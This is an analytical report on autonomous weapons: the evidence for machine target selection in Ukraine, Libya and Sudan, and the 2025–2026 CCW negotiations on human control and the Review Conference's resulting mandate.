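Footage of an impact seldom resolves the rest. Suppose a drone flies through the mosque's upper window in an area where jamming blocks radio signals. At least three explanations are possible:

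- An operator steered it all the way through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.
- An operator picked the window on a screen, and software guided the drone over the last few hundred metres.
- The drone searched the district and picked the window itself.

Only the last is an autonomous attack, but a video taken from the street would look the same in all three cases.

Human Rights Watch lists two drones used in Ukraine under the heading of autonomy, the Ukrainian Saker Scout and the Russian Lancet. For the Saker Scout, it cites an October 2023 Forbes article whose headline claims that Ukrainian drones attack Russian forces "without human oversight". For the Lancet, it refers to a reported target-recognition feature, which could assist an operator or replace one. This is press evidence about what the drones can do, and it does not establish the human role in any particular attack.

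The best-known claim about Libya concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Human Rights Watch writes that forces affiliated with the Government of National Accord "reportedly" used it, citing a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. A report by named officials is better evidence than a headline, but how the weapons were programmed does not establish that one chose its own target on a given day, or that it killed anyone when it did.

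Both sides in Sudan's civil war use armed drones, but this alone does not establish whether a person or a machine selects the targets. No public source appears to document an attack there in which a machine selected the target.

It is likely that people still select most drone targets in these wars and that a few drones can attack on their own, as some probably have. But no public evidence from any of the three countries shows that a particular strike hit a particular victim without a person choosing the target.

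### The checklist for two attacks

The five questions about human control set out earlier apply to the school strike at Minab, as a case of decision support, and to the reported use of the Kargu-2 in Libya, as a possible autonomous attack.

| Question | Minab | Kargu-2 in Libya |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person deciding know? | The database listed a Guard facility. What the approving officer saw is unknown | Unknown |
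| How long did that person have? | Much of the work on the target list took minutes. The time for final approval is unknown | Unknown |
| Could that person refuse? | Unknown | Someone could presumably have chosen not to launch. Any later chance to refuse is unknown |
| Could anyone stop the attack? | Unknown | Doubtful if there was no data link. Whether there was one is unknown |
| Who answers for it? | Centcom ran the campaign. No officer's name is public | An armed force, according to the UN panel. No individual's name is public |

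The Minab column is fuller only because officials talked about the strike. If their account is right, the strike fails the first question regardless of the other answers, since nobody who approved it could have known that the target was a school and still judged the strike lawful. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check sources other than the database.

Most of the missing answers about Minab probably exist in Pentagon files, because a US headquarters keeps records of who approved a target and when. The missing answers about Libya may not exist anywhere. A drone that flies into its target usually destroys whatever it recorded on board, and a militia may never have written down what it set the drone to look for.

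### What outsiders can establish without the records

Observers can learn much about an attack without the attacker's help. At Minab they identified the missile, dated the wall around the school and counted many of the dead. They can learn more by comparing several attacks. If strikes repeatedly hit homes shortly after the target has left, outsiders can infer that nobody is checking in real time whether the target is still there, even without knowing whether a person or a program proposed the address.

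Investigators can also examine a drone that failed to explode. Its software may show that the drone could select targets, and a surviving log might show that it did. Without a log, the software shows only a capability, just as a rifle's having an automatic setting does not show how a soldier fired it.

Outsiders cannot see how a person used the time before a strike. The ruins of a mosque look the same whether an officer studied it for ten minutes and made an honest mistake or approved the strike in five seconds. This makes official assurances about human control almost impossible to disprove, and accusations of full autonomy almost as hard. Guyot and Moyes want states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause, and to make the systems traceable. A useful record of a single strike would include the recommendation as shown on screen, the time between alert and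 approval, and any dismissed warnings.

The report on Minab may contain some of this. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but Pentagon leaders intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon would decide when the report was complete, and said in October that the investigation was still under way.

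## What states have agreed and refused in treaty talks

No treaty specifically requires an armed force to record how a weapon selected its target, or to involve a person in selecting it. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, blinding lasers and other arms. The talks began as informal meetings of experts, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over after 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the Group concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). This conclusion mostly restated states' existing obligations.

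The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on governments that used this rule to prevent progress. An agreed text is therefore good evidence of the minimum every party will accept, but poor evidence of what most of them want. A clause may be missing because one government refused it, even if a hundred others supported it.

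### The December 2025 draft and what became of it

The Group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was its first to last three years, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The Group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he kept revising.

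The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. The text was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the early hours of the 5th. Much of what delegates said that week is recorded only in the UN's automatic transcripts, which are unofficial and contain obvious errors. Written accounts by Human Rights Watch and the ICRC support the transcripts on several main points.

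| Measure | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assessment | A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | The final report requires human judgement but leaves out ethics |
| Limits on the operation | Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The Chair's proposed text dropped the number of engagements; several states wanted it back |
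| Changes by the system | No significant change to the mission without human intervention | A clause on this was still in the text on the last day |
| Deactivation | People can switch the weapon off in time, or it can disable itself, or both | Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" only, within a defined perimeter | The limit on objects had gone by July |

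The number of engagements a weapon is allowed determines when a person must review its use. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, records Norway's argument that a weapon should need some kind of new authorisation after a set number of attacks. If the limit were one, a drone that had hit a firing position on the edge of town could not go on to attack the mosque until somebody approved it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered this limit, but wanted the text to mention it explicitly. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked for the wording to be restored. Neither the Chair's later summary of the report nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts shows whether they succeeded.

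Israel proposed a much weaker rule for changes a weapon makes to its own mission, allowing any change that would not violate the law. Suppose a drone finds no gunmen in its search area and extends the search by two streets, which brings the mosque within range. The December draft would require a person to step in if that change is significant, while Israel's proposal would let the drone extend the search by itself as long as doing so was lawful.

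The December clause on deactivation was loose from the start, because either an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy it. A drone that destroyed itself after two hours would have complied even if nobody could recall it before then.

### Why delegates argued about word order

During the final session, the Chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". People might instead exercise their judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, plan the mission or activate the weapon.

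Pakistan objected that only people limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text attached the word "human" only to judgement, someone could read it to mean that a machine may control itself. Britain supported the new word order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Software can also enforce a limit that a person has set, as when a virtual fence stops a drone from leaving its area.

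Even the strongest supporters of human control did not ask for a person to steer the weapon throughout, which narrowed the disagreement. Norway and Pakistan said so expressly. The ICRC told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Singapore gave the practical reason that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

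States disagreed over whether someone must be able to act on a new judgement after launch. The Chair's proposed text let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use would be lawful. Norway read this to mean that a decision before activation is always enough. It argued that Article 57 also requires people to reassess when circumstances change, and proposed that they keep the capacity to put the new judgement into effect. Israel objected that the same sentence might require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not require.

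Suppose the commander launches a drone over the district at one o'clock, after judging that attacks on firing positions there would be lawful. By ten past two, the platoon has escaped and eighty people are in the mosque's courtyard. Norway's wording would require that someone could still make a new judgement and apply it to the drone. Israel's would require the strike to be lawful, whether a person or a machine had checked. An excessive strike would still be unlawful under Israel's wording, but nobody would have to be in a position to prevent it.

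Pakistan described the difference well. Care is a standard of conduct, it said, while capacity is an ability to act.

The final report used the new word order. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, the Chair described the report as requiring control and human judgement. He said it also specifies how people exercise them, but his summary doesn't make clear whether it includes Norway's point about reassessment.

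### What negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch lists four losses in the final report:

- References to the design and development of weapons.
- The reference to ethical considerations.
- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.
- References to international law as a whole, which the report narrows to IHL.

The December draft did not require predictability or explainability. The ICRC, which considered these requirements essential, says the July draft included them, so negotiators added them and removed them again within nine months. In this respect, the final report was weaker than the July draft but not clearly weaker than the December one.

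According to the Chair, the report requires instead that a weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood". He had explained this choice on 3 September, in another UN transcript, by saying that nobody can guarantee that a person will understand something. That is true, but it makes the requirement easier to meet. A manufacturer's clear manual on how often its drone mistakes sunlight on glass for gunfire could be enough, even if the commander who sends the drone over a mosque never reads it.

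Traceability would have mattered most after a bad strike. If an army has no duty to make a drone's choices traceable, investigators may not be able to tell whether the drone misclassified a reflection as a muzzle flash or a person gave it the wrong area to search.

The Chair deleted a paragraph barring states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He said some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to cover transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

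Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on weakening the text. It campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to present the outcome this way, but other evidence supports part of its account. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought forward "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. On the scope of the law, the transcripts show that Israel asked to limit one central clause to international humanitarian law, and that the United States proposed the phrase "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

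The Chair's summary uses nearly the same phrase as the United States, and that phrase may be broader than Human Rights Watch suggests. Norway understood it to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. A narrower reading that left out human rights law would matter at the mosque once the gunmen had fled and the soldiers faced only an angry crowd, because police rules on the use of force come from human rights law.

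The public record contains less about Russia's part. On 3 September its delegate called the revised draft a step in the right direction and said some points needed more work, without specifying which. Human Rights Watch may well be right about Russia's role in the cuts, but these statements don't confirm it.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon could still fit this description if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

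The final version adds an exception for a "specific group of targets". According to a UN transcript, the Chair read out the Group's understanding of this exception on the last day. People planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon finds objects in that category, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

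The distinction resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves. A weapon that selects which of three trucks behind the mosque to hit first would fall within the exception if an officer has picked out those trucks as a group. A drone that an officer sends to attack any firing position in the district counts as autonomous, because the officer has chosen only a category of target.

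A crowd makes the exception harder to apply. Suppose an officer sees four gunmen leave the window and walk into the courtyard among thirty civilians. She designates "those four" and releases a drone to find them. She has determined the group herself, so a government could claim the exception. But the drone still has to work out which four of the thirty-four people she meant, and if it chose wrongly it would kill a civilian. The exception would be safer if it applied only while the weapon continuously tracked the people or objects the officer had identified. A weapon that lost them and had to search again would count as autonomous.

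The Chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do. The Group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. Classifying a drone under the definition therefore does not require proof that it selected its own target in a particular attack, and a government could not exclude the drone by promising that an operator always approves its targets.

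The definition does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender and Maven as officials and journalists have described them. The December draft included measures for states to reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces, but only for autonomous weapons. Neither measure would protect an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name on a list, or the people in the targeted house.

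### Türkiye's reading of "control"

Shortly before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record. It would join the consensus, but on these terms:

- References to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- The word "must" reflects existing obligations, and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
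- Accepting the text does not mean accepting that its rules are customary law, which would apply regardless of the treaties a state has joined.
- The clause on changes by the system still allows autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised, including navigation and self-protection.

Türkiye added that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The first of these terms is partly uncontroversial, since Norway and Pakistan also rejected constant direct control. Türkiye's refusal to treat the text as evidence of customary law has larger consequences. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out in detail the duty to verify targets, but a state outside the Protocol is bound by that duty only under customary law. A lawyer might have cited the consensus report to show that every CCW party accepts a certain standard of human judgement, and Türkiye's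 statement makes that argument harder to use against Türkiye.

Agreement on a phrase is weaker evidence of a shared position than it appears. Norway and Türkiye joined the same consensus, but Norway thinks the law requires people to be able to apply new judgements after a weapon is launched, while Türkiye promised only to follow whatever law already binds it.

### The mosque under the agreed text

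The December draft does not mention human shields, places of worship or cultural property. It forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects and requires users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, as the law already does. Neither the Chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account suggests that negotiators added anything on these three subjects.

The general measures would help a little. A commander who followed the December draft would limit her drone to the district, to two hours and perhaps to a single attack. A responsible person would assess the law before launch, and the drone could not significantly change its mission by itself. Even then, the drone could hit the mosque at ten past two, when the platoon no longer needed help. The draft should stop her from using the drone, because it bans the use of weapons whose effects she cannot anticipate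 and limit as IHL requires. By its own terms, that ban applies a standard already in the law.

The clause restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects" would have done the most to protect the mosque. The ICRC reads it as a limit to military objectives by nature, which would exclude any mosque. But "military object" is not the usual legal term, and a government could argue that a mosque becomes one while gunmen fire from it. The clause was gone by July. In August the ICRC asked for clearer wording and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. As far as public accounts show, the final session adopted neither proposal.

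Existing law on religious sites remains more specific than the December draft of the Geneva text. The 1999 Protocol on cultural property requires an officer commanding a force to decide on an attack, while the draft requires only that "a human" assess the legal obligations and does not specify when.

### The arguments for and against binding rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions. It argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The United States thinks a single standard of control could not suit every weapon and might restrict forces whose enemies ignore it.

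The three governments have a point, because the law on killing worshippers is the same whichever weapon an army uses. If a strike on the crowded courtyard would be excessive, it is already unlawful without a new treaty.

On 3 September the American delegate also raised a technical concern that has some merit. Because the parties belong to different treaties, the delegate said, the text must state legal rules accurately and label anything else as not law. States that never joined the Protocol would have reason to object if a consensus document described one of its rules as binding on everyone.

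But statements at the final session weaken the claim that existing law is enough. Norway said that the law requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, while Israel said that it does not require a human determination at all. The law cannot guide the commander of a drone over the mosque if governments disagree about whether anyone has to look at the courtyard again. Russia's proposal to let each state choose its form of control would leave that disagreement in place. Austria warned against such a "myriad of national approaches".

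Supporters of a treaty give other reasons. Panama argued that nobody can determine who is legally responsible for a violation unless people stay in control. Amnesty International, in the joint statement that Human Rights Watch published, wants limits before armies come to depend on these weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office fears armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people. A treaty could reduce the number of such weapons that governments make, sell or lose, though it would not stop a gang from building one.

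Support for a protocol does not depend simply on whether a state is at war. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). China told the preparatory meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW, and wanted a next step that everyone could accept.

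### The committee vote and the Review Conference

Estimates of how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties (about 55 per cent). News reports from November put the number of states that favoured binding rules at around or just over 100.

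In New York in October 2026, a larger majority approved a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC described the resolution as a call by 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's 193 members, to negotiate an instrument. But "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so the vote does not show that 163 governments would accept binding limits. The committee votes by majority, so governments can express support without persuading opponents, and its resolutions oblige nobody to start negotiations.

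The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Group had recommended that the conference consider and endorse the Group's elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the talks ended past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after hours of argument over a few words.

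Some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The mandate gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

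Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. One diplomat from a country that wants new law said the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The outcome goes further than the earlier mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument and not only its elements, but it postpones the main dispute. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in November, and any of them can block a protocol in 2028 under the same consensus rule. They could accept a political declaration instead, and might then interpret "control" as loosely as Türkiye does.

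Some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the existing UN framework, according to InfoCom. Governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, after talks under the CCW failed to produce one. A separate treaty could include the strict limits dropped from the Geneva text, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the mine ban.
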